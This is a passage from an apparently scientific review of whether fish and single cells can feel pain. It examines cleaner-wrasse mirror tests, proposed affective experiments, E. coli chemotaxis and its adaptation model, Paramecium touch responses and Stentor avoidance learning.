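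But the sceptics' own standard is no better. In his critique, Rose demands "proof of conscious awareness" before anyone may speak of pain in fish. Nobody has such proof for rats or human infants, so scientists who applied the demand consistently would have to suspend judgement about every creature that cannot talk. Rose would answer that rats, unlike trout, have a cortex. But then his objection rests on anatomy, and no behaviour of a fish, however complex, could change his mind. A sceptic who thinks experiments matter should be able to describe a result that would count in favour of fish pain.

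Researchers also disagree about why pain would evolve. Sneddon, in *Pain in aquatic animals*, suggests that a warning system that helps animals avoid life-threatening injury would be adaptive. But nociception already provides a warning, and a fish that fled and learned without feeling anything would escape injury just as well. Rose and colleagues doubt that consciousness would be of any use to fish. Nobody knows what consciousness is for in people, so neither argument is strong.

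The two sides are closer on how fish should be treated than their language suggests. Rose wrote in his critique that people should be concerned about the welfare of fish whether or not they feel pain, because stress can damage their health. Steven Cooke, one of Rey Planellas's co-authors, also signed the sceptical paper of 2023. The two sides could still design an experiment together. A good candidate would be the zebrafish choice test, repeated with more fish and a later test in clean water. Each side would state beforehand what it would conclude from either result.

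## Memory and mirror tests in fish

Injured fish rub, rock and avoid places where they were harmed, but animals with most of the brain removed do similar things. Some researchers have therefore turned to abilities that people seem to have only when they are aware. One is acting on a stimulus after a short delay, which people with blindsight cannot do. Recognising oneself and remembering a particular past event also seem to require awareness in people. Mason and Lavery count success in such tasks as evidence of awareness, but acknowledge that nobody has studied self-recognition or memory of particular events in spinal, decerebrate or unaware subjects, and that doing so would probably be impossible. The link between these abilities and awareness is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one.

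### Cleaner wrasse in front of a mirror

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup marked chimpanzees where they could see the mark only in a mirror. The ones that were used to mirrors touched the mark, which Gallup took as a sign that they recognised themselves. About 65 per cent of children pass a similar test by eighteen months.

The first fish reported to pass the mark test was the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, describe ten wild-caught wrasse that each lived alone in a tank with a mirror on one wall. Seven of them attacked their reflections at first. The attacks stopped within a week, and on the third and fourth days these fish behaved oddly in front of the mirror about 36 times an hour, for example by swimming upside down. They did not do this in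 front of a real wrasse behind glass.

The researchers then anaesthetised eight of the fish and injected a small brown spot of soft plastic under the skin. Four were marked on the throat, which a wrasse cannot see directly. Fish have no hands to touch a mark with, but many species scrape their skin on rocks or sand to remove parasites. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in total. None did so before the injection, after an injection of transparent plastic, or while a sheet covered the mirror. The four fish marked on the head also scraped more, but some of them had scraped their faces before, so the researchers did not count this as evidence.

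Kohda and colleagues concluded that the wrasse had passed the mirror test but that this did not make them self-aware. They thought the fish probably treated the reflection as part of their own body, without any wider idea of themselves.

### Is it only a reaction to parasites?

Gallup rejected the result. He told National Geographic that a wrasse might scrape its throat to warn what it takes to be another fish about a parasite. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?* he argued that the researchers had made the marks look like parasites, and that wrasse have an "evolutionary, hardwired preoccupation" with such spots. Findings in the 2019 paper partly counter this objection. Wrasse normally bite parasites off, but the fish did not bite at identical spots that the researchers put on the mirror, and these spots did not make them scrape.

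de Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, raised another problem, which is that the injected spot might itch or hurt. Rhesus monkeys fail the ordinary mirror test, but after surgeons have fixed an implant to their heads they use a mirror to groom around it. Feeling something and seeing it at the same time may help an animal to connect the reflection with its own body. The transparent injections show that the sensation alone does not make a wrasse scrape, but they do not rule out this combination.

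The Osaka laboratory responded with further experiments, reported in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022).

| Condition | Fish tested | Throat scraping |
|---|---|---|
| Brown mark, mirror uncovered | 14 | All 14 fish |
| Brown mark, mirror covered | The same 14 | None |
| Blue or green mark, mirror uncovered | 6 of the 14 | None |
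| Brown mark injected about 3 mm deep instead of less than 1 mm | 6 | About 2.5 times an hour without a mirror and 2.75 with one |
| Marked fish looking at another marked wrasse through glass | 6 | None |
| Marked fish seeing a mirror for the first time | 9 | 5 fish, less often than those used to mirrors |

If scraping were a signal to another wrasse, as Gallup suggested, the fish that faced a marked neighbour should have scraped. They did not, which is strong evidence against his suggestion. The deep injections show that a wrasse irritated by a mark scrapes whether or not there is a mirror. The fish with shallow marks did not scrape without a mirror, so their marks probably caused little or no irritation.

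The wrasse responded only to marks that looked like parasites and not to blue or green ones, which supports Gallup on one point. This is compatible with self-recognition, as people also ignore a harmless speck on their clothes. But it means the test partly measures how much an animal minds the mark. Across the two studies, 17 of 18 wrasse passed, compared with about 40 per cent of 97 chimpanzees, and it would be odd to conclude that wrasse know themselves better than chimpanzees do. Failure is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Scientific American's *A Tiny Reef Fish Can Recognize Itself in a Mirror*, one of the researchers had earlier tested African cichlids, which seemed to explore their reflections but never tried to remove the mark. They may not have cared about it.

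### Photographs and first encounters

A fish might learn that the image in the mirror moves whenever it does, and use this to work out where the mark is. A photograph does not move, so the same laboratory tested wrasse with photographs. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, report that wrasse unused to mirrors attacked photographs of themselves about as often as photographs of strangers, roughly 25 times in five minutes. After passing the mirror test, they attacked their own photograph 1.4 times and a stranger's 20 times. When shown composite photographs, the wrasse mostly left alone their own face on a stranger's body, but attacked a stranger's face on their own body.

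They then showed eight wrasse that had never been marked a photograph of themselves with a brown spot on the throat. Six scraped their throats. None did so after seeing a photograph of themselves without a spot or of a familiar fish with a spot. This is the best answer to de Waal, because the fish had received no injection that could have itched. But the evidence is weaker than "six of eight" suggests, because one fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes and three fish scraped only once. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) report in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* that wrasse that have passed the mirror test also form a mental image of their size.

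In the latest of these experiments, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025, *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*) marked nine wrasse on the throat before the fish had ever seen a mirror. Most attacked the reflection, then moved about in front of it while watching it, and then stopped doing both. Six scraped their throats within two hours. Some days later, three wrasse picked up pieces of shrimp, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down. The researchers think these fish were exploring how mirrors work. They conclude that the wrasse were self-aware before they saw a mirror, and that self-awareness is probably widespread among vertebrates.

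This conclusion goes much further than the one from 2019, and the main result behind it is ambiguous. The 2022 paper acknowledged that sceptics could take quick scraping by fish new to mirrors as evidence against self-recognition, because Gallup and a colleague expected animals without mirror experience to respond less or not at all. Three years later the same laboratory took quick scraping as evidence for self-recognition. The later reading has some support, since people who have never seen a mirror recognise themselves within minutes. But if slow and quick scraping both count in favour of self-recognition, we cannot learn much from the timing.

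Other researchers remain divided on whether the wrasse recognises itself. Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, accept clear evidence of self-recognition only for humans and some great apes. Reiss (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, includes the wrasse among the species with such evidence, but only "to some extent". Tierwelt's *Putzerlippfisch erkennt sich im Spiegel* (November 2026) still described the matter as disputed. All the wrasse experiments above come from one laboratory in Osaka, so a successful replication elsewhere would add more than another variation there.

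### Learning across a gap, and memory for order

In ordinary conditioning, a light stays on until a shock comes, and the animal learns to expect the shock when it sees the light. In trace conditioning, the light goes off some time before the shock, so the animal has to retain some trace of the light. Psychologists long believed that people could learn through trace conditioning only if they understood how the two events were related.

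Rey Planellas and colleagues report that fish need the dorsolateral pallium, a region that resembles the hippocampus, to remember the order in which things happened. The region also supports transitive inference. For example, an animal that has learned to choose A over B and B over C will choose A over C the first time it sees that pair. Cleaner wrasse can make such inferences. The review connects these abilities with proposals that the hippocampus helps to produce conscious experience in mammals.

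Trace conditioning is weaker evidence of consciousness than it once seemed. According to Mason and Lavery, decerebrate guinea pigs can learn this way, and so can people who are asleep or do not notice the signal. Macaques with damage to the visual cortex learned that a cue in the blind part of their visual field predicted juice. Victoria Braithwaite, one of the three biologists behind the 2003 trout experiments, later co-wrote a paper concluding that trace conditioning does not by itself indicate consciousness. A harder version, in which the animal has to learn how long the gap between signal and shock lasts, may still require awareness. Experiments on fish would therefore be more informative if they tested timing, for instance whether the fish respond just before the shock is due.

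Transitive inference may also have a simple explanation. Experimenters usually train a longer series, A to E, and test B against D, because A always wins and E always loses. But B has appeared beside A, which always brings a reward, and may have become attractive by association. An animal could then choose B without working out any order. Memory for sequences is harder to explain so simply, especially when an animal has to use a single past episode in a new way. Ergorul and Eichenbaum presented rats with four smells, one after another, in different places. They then offered two of the smells, or two of the places, and rewarded the rat for picking the one it had met earlier. The rats succeeded, although Ergorul and Eichenbaum noted that this does not prove the rats relived the episode as a person might.

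### Seeing without hurting

If these results hold up and a wrasse consciously sees itself in the mirror, then the view that fish experience nothing at all is wrong. But an injury might still not hurt them, because a animal can see without being able to feel pain, as people born unable to feel pain do.

Mason and Lavery think that passing the mirror test requires awareness of what one sees and of one's own movements. The photographs cast doubt on the second requirement, because a fish that has learned its own face need not compare movements. Neither kind of awareness is pleasant or unpleasant, and most memory tests use lights, smells and places that the animal has no reason to like or dislike. Success on these tests would still make pain in fish somewhat more likely, since it would remove the objection that their brains cannot support any experience. Failure would be only weak evidence against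 pain, because a one-year-old child who fails the mirror test can certainly be in pain.

### Tests of how a fish feels

Mason and Lavery suggest closing this gap by building something good or bad into the tests. One of their proposals borrows a method from drug research. A rat gets food for pressing one lever when it has received a drug and another when it has not, so its choice indicates its internal state. Rats trained with a drug that causes anxiety also pressed the drug lever after meeting a cat. Rats trained to press one lever when they had an alcohol hangover also pressed it during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour shift in their daily schedule.

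A fish could learn to bump one target after an injection of acid and another after salt water. Because people can sometimes guess correctly about stimuli they are not aware of, Mason and Lavery would require more than 90 per cent correct answers, penalise wrong ones and let the animal decline to answer. A delay before the choice would be a further safeguard.

A pass would be good evidence that the fish was aware of some internal state, but the state might not be unpleasant, since the man who feels dangerous heat only as a tingling would also pass easily. The result would be more convincing if the fish also chose the acid target after a very different bad experience, as the rats did after meeting the cat, although a shared stress hormone could also cause this. A failure would be informative only if the same fish had learned the task with a neutral signal, such as a light. Otherwise the task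 might have been too difficult for it.

Their second proposal is a "mirror test with biting parasite". An animal that is familiar with mirrors repeatedly receives two kinds of mark on its head, where it can see them only in a mirror. One is uncomfortable and the other is harmless. Later the experimenter puts each mark, now without discomfort, on a part of the body the animal can see directly, such as the tail. If the animal reacts more strongly to the mark that used to be uncomfortable, it has connected a bad sensation with the sight of that mark on itself.

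Blue and green would be better colours for this test than brown, because wrasse ignore blue and green marks but already scrape brown spots on their sides. The deep injections of 2022 also show that an experimenter can make a mark irritating enough for a wrasse to scrape it. A sceptic could attribute a pass to simple conditioning, in which the fish learned to associate blue with irritation. Mason and Lavery would therefore also put the marks on an object or the tank wall, where a fish that had merely learned to dislike blue should react as well. A failure would be ambiguous, because a fish has little reason to respond to a mark that no longer itches.

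The third proposal adapts the experiment with the four smells. The animal would meet different smells or places while hungry, threatened with injury or enjoying a reward, and would later have to identify the one it met when it felt worse. Fish already avoid places where they received shocks, so avoidance alone would not be new evidence. The test could instead reward the fish for choosing the place where it had been worse off, so that a fish that merely avoided that place would choose wrongly. Success after a single episode would suggest that the fish remembers something about its own past state. Failure might only reflect poor memory for single episodes, unless the fish could pass the ordinary version with smells and places.

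When Mason and Lavery published these ideas in 2022, nobody had run any of the three tests on fish. Later wrasse experiments have examined faces, body size and the speed of recognition, but none has used an unpleasant mark as Mason and Lavery suggested.

All three tests would also need to be tried on people, who can say whether they felt anything while passing. The same applies to tests of learning new actions, which Mason and Lavery consider a promising sign of feeling. They propose giving volunteers a lever, a button and a switch, with rewards and punishments too faint or brief to notice, to see whether anyone comes to prefer one of them. If people cannot learn this way, existing results from fish would be much stronger evidence of feeling. Siamese fighting fish have learned to swim through hoops for the chance to display to a rival. Goldfish have learned to jump a hurdle to change a pair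 of lights from a pattern that signalled a shock to one that signalled safety.

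## How bacteria and protists detect and avoid harm

Bacteria and protists have no nerves, and their responses to harm are easier to trace than those of fish. In *E. coli*, biologists know nearly every protein that links detecting a repellent to a change in swimming, and can describe the process with a few equations. In *Paramecium*, they can record the voltage across the cell's membrane while the cell responds to a touch. With these details, we can check which of the supposed signs of pain in fish require a nervous system.

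### From a repellent to a new direction

*E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, the long filaments on its surface, about 100 times a second. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a "run". If even one turns clockwise, it leaves the bundle and the cell "tumbles" on the spot. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, the average run lasts about a second and the average tumble about a tenth of a second. Cells swim at 20 to 60 micrometres a second, and an average run covers 35 micrometres, more than fifteen times the cell's length. After a tumble in a thin liquid, the cell sets off at an average angle of 68° to its old course, which it partly keeps, since fully random turns would average 90°.

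A repellent makes tumbles more frequent, in these steps:

1. The repellent acts on receptors, proteins that span the cell's membrane. A cell has about 10,000 of them, according to Nesin and Chandrankunnel (2025), in *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria*. They are of five types, and the two commonest are Tar and Tsr.
2. The receptors switch between an active and an inactive state. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, cite measurements suggesting that they do so in teams of 10 to 20 pairs. A repellent makes the active state more likely, and an attractant makes it less likely.
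3. Active receptors switch on CheA, a kinase, which is an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins. CheA attaches a phosphate group to itself and then passes it to a small protein called CheY.
4. CheY carrying phosphate diffuses through the cell to the motors that turn the flagella and makes them more likely to turn clockwise.
5. A motor reverses, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles.
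6. A further protein, CheZ, soon removes the phosphate from CheY. The flagella bundle together again and the cell runs in its new direction.

After a tumble, the cell's new direction may be worse than the old one, in which case it soon tumbles again. When the repellent is getting weaker, the cell tumbles less often and runs longer, so over many runs it drifts away, even though none of these steps points it away from the repellent.

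An *E. coli* cell is too short to compare the concentrations at its two ends before random collisions with water molecules turn it around. Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that it instead compares concentrations as it swims. It does this rather badly. Endres cites an estimate by Henry Mattingly and colleagues that only about 1 per cent of the information available at the cell's surface reaches the kinase. In their simulations, an ideal cell that used all of this information drifted a few times faster. This is a reason to be wary of describing bacteria as finely tuned perceivers, although an organism with poor senses could still feel something.

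### How the cell adapts

To compare the present with the recent past, *E. coli* records the past as methyl groups on its receptors, each made of one carbon and three hydrogen atoms. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups, and the enzyme CheB removes them. The more methyl groups a receptor carries, the more likely it is to be active.

Let A be the active fraction of the kinase and m the average number of methyl groups on a receptor. Hansen and colleagues assume that CheR works only on inactive teams of receptors and CheB only on active ones. In simplified form, m then changes at the rate

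dm/dt = k_R(1 − A) − k_B·A

where k_R and k_B are constants for how fast the two enzymes work. The methylation level stops changing when the enzymes are in balance, that is, when k_R(1 − A) = k_B·A. Solving this for A gives the adapted activity:

A* = k_R/(k_R + k_B)

This formula does not include the repellent's concentration, so the activity returns to A* at any background concentration. Suppose CheB works twice as fast as CheR, so k_B = 2k_R. Then A* is 1/3, the value Hansen and colleagues used in their simulations, and the rate equation simplifies to dm/dt = k_R(1 − 3A). The table shows what happens when a cell meets a repellent strong enough to raise A to 0.6, with the last three columns in units of k_R.

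| Moment | A | Methyl groups added | Methyl groups removed | Net change in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repellent | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Repellent arrives | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 | −0.80 |
| Partly adapted | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.35 |
| Adapted, repellent still there | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Repellent disappears | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.29 | +0.57 |

The 0.14 in the last row comes from the standard model of the receptors, in which a given amount of repellent multiplies a receptor's odds of being active by a fixed factor. When A rises from 1/3 to 0.6, the odds go from 1:2 to 3:2, a factor of three. By the fourth row, the loss of methyl groups has cancelled this factor. When the repellent disappears, the odds fall to a third of 1:2, or 1:6, so A becomes 1/7. The cell now tumbles less than usual and keeps swimming in the same direction until CheR restores the missing methyl groups.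 In this sense the methylation level is a memory, lasting a few seconds, of how bad the surroundings were.

Clausznitzer, Oleksiuk and colleagues (2010), in *Chemotactic response and adaptation dynamics in Escherichia coli*, measured signalling in living cells by the light from fluorescent proteins. Adaptation was much faster when the kinase was too active, as after a repellent, than when it was not active enough. Their data fitted better when the removal of methyl groups depended on A³ instead of A. If we adjust the constants so that A* is still 1/3, the A³ version removes methyl groups more than three times as fast as the A version at A = 0.6. Clausznitzer and colleagues suggest that this fast adaptation keeps the tumble short, so that the cell reorients quickly and swims on. They also found that activity does not return all the way to its old level after a large change, so the claim that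 it does so "whatever the background" is only approximately true.

### Fading responses and fading pain

A bacterium's response to a stimulus fades while the stimulus is still there. This is similar in one way to how hot bath water may sting at first and feel merely warm a minute later. In both cases, internal processes reduce the response, so the cell and the bather respond more to a change than to a steady level.

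But much human pain does not fade like this. A burn keeps hurting after the hand has left the stove, and the skin around it becomes so tender that a light touch hurts. In *E. coli*, activity returns to A* even if the repellent is still doing damage, and the cell is no more responsive the next time. In the equation, only a change in the enzymes has a lasting effect. For example, cells with more CheR settle at a higher rate of tumbling. This differs from chronic pain because the extra tumbling does not protect an injury.

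Livne and Vaknin (2022), in *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors*, found that bacteria followed an attractant almost as well with a repellent spread evenly through the liquid as without it. This held in acid down to pH 4.8 and in up to 1 millimole per litre of indole, a compound that gut bacteria make. By contrast, a trout with acid in its lips largely ignored a strange object it would normally have avoided. If pain captures attention, the trout's behaviour fits pain better than the bacteria's does. This is modest evidence, because the acid was injuring the trout, while the bacteria could probably cope with theirs.

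None of this rules out the cell briefly feeling something each time the repellent increases. Theories of consciousness differ on whether the equations are compatible with such a feeling.

### What makes a chemical repellent

*E. coli* avoids many substances, including acids, indole, very concentrated sugar and some human hormones. Many are harmful at high concentrations. In their review *Deciphering Bacterial Chemorepulsion*, Fu and Feng (2024) suggest that avoiding hormones in the gut helps the bacteria escape the hormones' antibacterial effects. But the receptors detect the chemicals, not the harm they cause. Livne and Vaknin concluded that the behaviour they saw did not depend on any damage from the repellents.

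A single receptor protein can also determine whether a chemical attracts or repels bacteria. Livne and Vaknin found that mutants without the receptor Tsr swam towards both acid and indole, while mutants without the receptor Tar swam away from them. Normal cells, which have both receptors, swam away too, but less strongly from acid. Concentration also matters. According to Fu and Feng, *E. coli* moves towards protocatechuic acid, a plant compound, below 50 micromoles per litre and away from it at higher concentrations, which inhibit its growth.

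Indole has negative valence for *E. coli* in the cell biologist's sense, but it is hard to find anything inside the cell that would make it unpleasant. The obvious candidate is the surge of phosphate on CheY, which accompanies worsening conditions in *E. coli*. But in *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium with much the same proteins, attractants raise the level of phosphate on CheY, which keeps the cell swimming straight. So if the surge were unpleasant for *E. coli*, that would have to be because of its role in the cell and not its chemistry.

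### Attractants against repellents

In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso tested how *E. coli* responds to an attractant and a repellent in the same place. They put thin glass tubes of the chemicals into a suspension of bacteria and counted the cells that swam in. More cells entered tubes containing both chemicals than tubes containing only the repellent, so the response depended on the balance between the two.

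Livne and Vaknin filled a 45-millimetre channel with fluorescent bacteria and placed a source containing an attractant and a repellent at one end. The attractant was a relative of the amino acid aspartate that the cells cannot digest. When the repellent was acid at pH 4.5, the bacteria gathered in a band some distance from the source, where the pH was above 5.2. When it was indole, they split into two groups, one near the source and one far from it. Adding more attractant drew the cells to the indole source. It moved them further from the acid source, because cells that have adapted to this attractant lose some of the attraction to acid that the Tar receptor produces.

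Livne and Vaknin call the first pattern a "trade-off" and the second "bet-hedging", but cells can produce both without a strategy. Each cell responds to the mixture around it. In the experiment with indole, the attractant's pull was apparently stronger than the indole's push close to the source and weaker further away, so cells that started in different places moved apart.

Bacteria can be attracted to a natural mixture that contains a chemical they avoid in pure form. Franco, Gentry-Lear and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating contradictions in enteric chemotactic stimuli*, found that *Salmonella*, which causes food poisoning, swims away from pure indole but strongly towards human faeces, which contain plenty of it. Faeces also contain serine, which attracts the bacteria, and both chemicals act through the receptor Tsr. *E. coli* and several related bacteria were also attracted to faeces.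 So a bacterium may swim towards something that slows its growth if there is enough food nearby, much as a hungry goldfish returns to a place where it has received shocks.

*E. coli* compares attractants and repellents on a common scale, the amount of phosphate on the protein CheY. Tar, Tsr and the other receptors all influence CheA, which passes phosphate to CheY, so serine (an attractant) and indole (a repellent) both change that amount. A cell can even balance two chemicals that it has never met together. A common scale can therefore exist without anything that looks like a feeling, which bears on the argument that goldfish need feelings to compare hunger with shock. Finding a common scale in goldfish would not be enough to show that they feel. However, goldfish can weigh food against a shock that they only remember, which *E. coli* does not do when it balances chemicals.

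### Heat, toxins and damage inside the cell

According to Fu and Feng, more than half of known bacterial species have flagella. The rest cannot use flagella to swim away from harm, and even a good swimmer cannot escape if the whole pond warms up. When bacteria cannot escape, they change their internal processes.

Heat makes proteins lose their shape. In *E. coli*, helper proteins called chaperones refold them. Normally, chaperones also bind a protein called σ32 and help keep its level low. When heat damages many proteins, the chaperones bind to those instead, and σ32 is free to switch on the genes for more chaperones. Once there are enough, they bind σ32 again and the response subsides. Toxins that break DNA set off a different response. A repressor protein normally keeps repair genes switched off. When a protein called RecA attaches to exposed strands of DNA, it causes the repressor to cut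 itself in two. The cell then makes repair enzymes and delays dividing.

Some bacteria also have a general response to many kinds of stress. In *B. subtilis* it depends on another sigma factor, σB. Sigma factors are parts of the gene-reading enzyme that determine which genes it reads. Nesin and Chandrankunnel report that σB switches on more than 150 genes under various environmental stresses. Its level rises and falls in pulses, and stress changes how often they occur. If conditions stay bad, some species form spores, which can survive for a long time without growing.

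Responses to misfolded proteins and broken DNA are in one way closer to nociception than chemotaxis is, because they are triggered by actual damage. But they are also the harm-avoidance responses that least suggest feeling. Human cells use a similar mechanism to make extra chaperones when they are too hot, and nobody reports feeling this happen. The cell might feel something that the person does not, but the evidence for that would have to come from something other than the response.

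Bacteria also don't bring all these responses together. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cell consciousness* that most bacterial sensory pathways operate independently, with no common decision process. Chemotaxis receptors are unusual in combining so many signals. Tar and Tsr even respond to temperature, so *E. coli* can steer by temperature using the same proteins with which it responds to food and indole.

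### Touching a *Paramecium*

*Paramecium* is between 0.1 and 0.3 millimetres long, big enough for a physiologist to insert an electrode. It swims at about a millimetre a second by beating thousands of short hairs called cilia. When it runs into something, it backs away, turns and sets off in a new direction, a response called the avoiding reaction. The reaction depends on the strength of the stimulus, according to *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* (Brette, 2021), a review of more than a century of work. A weak stimulus may produce only a gentle turn, while a very strong one can make the cell swim backwards for a long way and then turn in a complete circle.

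In 1969 Yutaka Naitoh and Roger Eckert reported how the voltage across a *Paramecium*'s membrane changes when a fine glass probe touches it. At rest, the inside of the cell is 20 to 30 millivolts more negative than the water outside. A touch at the front opens channels that let in positively charged calcium ions, so the inside becomes less negative. This change in voltage opens more calcium channels in the cilia. When the calcium concentration there rises above about 1 micromole per litre, the cilia reverse their stroke and the cell swims backwards. The calcium channels close within milliseconds, potassium ions flow out and restore the voltage, and pumps remove the calcium. The cell turns as the cilia at the front return to their normal stroke before those at the back.

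A touch at the rear instead opens channels that let potassium out, which makes the inside of the cell more negative. This opens a different set of calcium channels, in the main membrane rather than the cilia, and the cilia beat up to twice as fast in their normal direction. The cell swims forward, away from whatever touched it. The two kinds of touch channel overlap along the body, so a touch in the middle produces a mixture of both currents.

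When physiologists removed the cilia by shaking the cells in alcohol, the cells still responded electrically to touch but no longer produced the large calcium signal. This shows that touch detection is in the body of the cell and the channels that produce the calcium signal are in the cilia. When mutants whose ciliary calcium channels did not work were touched, only the cilia at the point of contact reversed their beat. In a normal cell, then, the electrical signal spreads the effect of a local touch to the whole surface.

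*Paramecium* also avoids bright light, alkaline water, quinine, and water much hotter or colder than it is used to. It avoids ATP, a chemical abundant inside cells that leaks out when they burst. When a laser heats the water next to it by 5 to 10°C, it can jump away within five thousandths of a second by firing tiny needles from its surface. However, it does not react to cane sugar until the solution is strong enough to draw water out of the cell and kill it. It also gives the avoiding reaction when nothing harmful is present. A *Paramecium* in a drop of weak acid, which attracts it, gives this reaction when it reaches the edge of the drop, and so stays inside.

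### How much of this is like nociception?

Because of these electrical signals, some biologists call *Paramecium* a "swimming neuron". The calcium channels in its cilia belong to a family also found in mammalian nerves and hearts, and its genome contains six genes for Piezo channels, which mammals use to detect touch. Touches in quick succession can add up to set off the large calcium signal, much as incoming signals add up in a nerve cell. Physiologists studying *Paramecium* discovered one common way that calcium channels shut themselves off, and later found it in neurons too.

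The differences between a nerve impulse and the impulse in *Paramecium* matter more for pain than the similarities. Most nerve impulses depend on sodium and are all or nothing, so a nociceptor signals a stronger stimulus mainly by firing more often. The impulse in *Paramecium* depends on calcium and varies in size, and a bigger impulse means a longer retreat. A nerve impulse also travels along a fibre to another cell, while the impulse in *Paramecium* acts directly on the cell's own cilia. The voltage changes almost everywhere in the cell at once. Brette's figures for the resistance of the membrane and the cell's contents imply that a voltage change would spread about 3 millimetres before losing most of its strength, much farther than the length of the cell.

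| Feature | Human nociception | *Paramecium* | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Specialised nerve cells | Channels and receptors in the cell's own membrane | Receptors in the cell's own membrane |
| Internal signal | Nerve impulses, mostly sodium | Graded calcium impulse | Phosphate on CheY |
| Stronger stimulus gives stronger response | Yes | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| Signal reserved for harm | Largely, in some nerve fibres | No, also obstacles and the loss of something attractive | No, also the loss of an attractant |
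| Where signals combine | Spinal cord and brain | Voltage of the whole cell | Activity of CheA |

Both cells detect threats, turn them into an internal signal, and move in a way that reduces their exposure, so some authors speak of nociception in single cells. The IASP definition rules that out, but it doesn't settle whether something similar happens in them. A more substantial difference is that these cells have no separate signal for harm. A person's nerves signal a burn and a light touch at least partly separately, and the two feel different. In *Paramecium*, hitting a wall, meeting quinine and reaching the edge of a drop of acid that attracts it can all trigger the same impulse and the same retreat. Even if that impulse came with a feeling, it is hard to see why it would be pain rather than, say, mild surprise.

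It is less clear that these cells lack a central integrator, because both combine their signals, as the last row of the table shows. But neither has a separate place where information about harm can be held, compared with other information and used later for a different action. The avoiding reaction is over within seconds, and the cell's next direction depends little on where the harm was. The methylation level in *E. coli* lasts a little longer than the stimulus, but it can only change how often the cell tumbles. Methylation also does not meet Key and Brown's condition for awareness, because CheR and CheB only correct the kinase's activity after it has changed and do not predict it.

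Even if *Paramecium* matched a nerve cell perfectly, that would be weak evidence that it feels pain. People feel pain with billions of neurons, and a single nociceptor can fire without the person feeling anything. The nociceptor is the closest human counterpart to *Paramecium*, and few scientists believe that a nociceptor feels pain by itself, apart from those who think that every cell is conscious.

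## Learning, choice and anaesthesia in single cells

Herbert Spencer Jennings, an American zoologist who studied protists around 1900, thought that if an amoeba were a large animal, people would attribute pleasure and pain to it on the same grounds as they do to a dog. Money (2026) quotes the remark in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* and thinks recent research supports it. Jennings was probably right about how people would react, but whether they would be right depends partly on what cells can do besides steering away from harm. The evidence cited most often is that cells seem to learn and that anaesthetics stop some of their responses.

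Biologists use "learning" to mean several things in cells. In habituation, a response fades when a harmless or unavoidable stimulus is repeated. In associative learning, an organism connects two events during its own life, as Pavlov's dogs did when a signal came before food. A cell can also inherit a connection that evolved by natural selection, and then it behaves as if it had learned the connection, although no individual cell ever did. Only associative learning has played much part in the debate about fish, and even there it is weak evidence of feeling, because a spinal cord cut off from the brain can learn too.

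### The escape responses of *Stentor*

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped protist, just visible to the naked eye, that anchors itself to debris in ponds and draws in food with its cilia. In 1906 Jennings described how it responded to a cloud of red carmine powder. Tomasik (2017), in *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms*, reproduces a summary by the biologist Dennis Bray. At first the cell took in the powder. Then it bent to one side, and if the powder kept coming, it briefly reversed its cilia and pushed the grains away. If that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the powder again, it contracted at once instead of bending first. After several rounds it contracted so violently that it broke its attachment, and it swam off to settle elsewhere.

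The powder was the same each time, so Jennings concluded that something inside the cell had changed. In 1967, Reynierse and Walsh reported that they could not reproduce his result, and most specialists stopped believing it. But Reynierse and Walsh had been unable to obtain *S. roeseli* and had used *Stentor coeruleus*, which prefers to swim and swam away when the powder arrived.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the experiment with the right species. Carmine seldom worked for them either, so they squirted the cells with tiny plastic beads in water containing sodium azide, a poison, and filmed them. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent away or reversed their cilia. When a cell both contracted and gave one of these milder responses, the milder one came first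 40 times out of 44. But few cells went through the whole sequence, and many skipped steps.

This confirms Jennings's order of responses but not necessarily his explanation. Contraction always came before detachment, as expected if contraction breaks the attachment. The order of the milder responses is more interesting, but Dexter and colleagues could not rule out that the cells were reacting to azide building up over several squirts. If a little azide makes a cell bend and more makes it contract, the same order would appear without any memory in the cell.

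Dexter and colleagues also counted how many times each cell contracted before detaching. The proportion of cells still attached after k contractions fell as e^(−0.689k), which is almost exactly (1/2)^k, so after each contraction a cell was about as likely to detach as to stay, however often it had contracted before. They call this decision-making and compare it to tossing a fair coin. The comparison fits the group better than it fits every individual cell. One cell contracted twenty times after a single squirt without detaching, which would happen about once in a million tries if each contraction were a fair coin toss. A molecular switch that flips at random could explain most of the pattern, and nothing in the pattern requires the cell to weigh its options.

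### Learning to ignore a stimulus

Habituation in single cells is no longer seriously disputed. *S. coeruleus* contracts when its dish is jolted, but after many identical jolts most cells stop contracting. A contracted cell cannot feed, so ignoring harmless jolts lets it keep feeding. Wood reported in 1969 that cells which had recovered their response lost it faster in a second series of jolts, so some trace of the first series must have remained.

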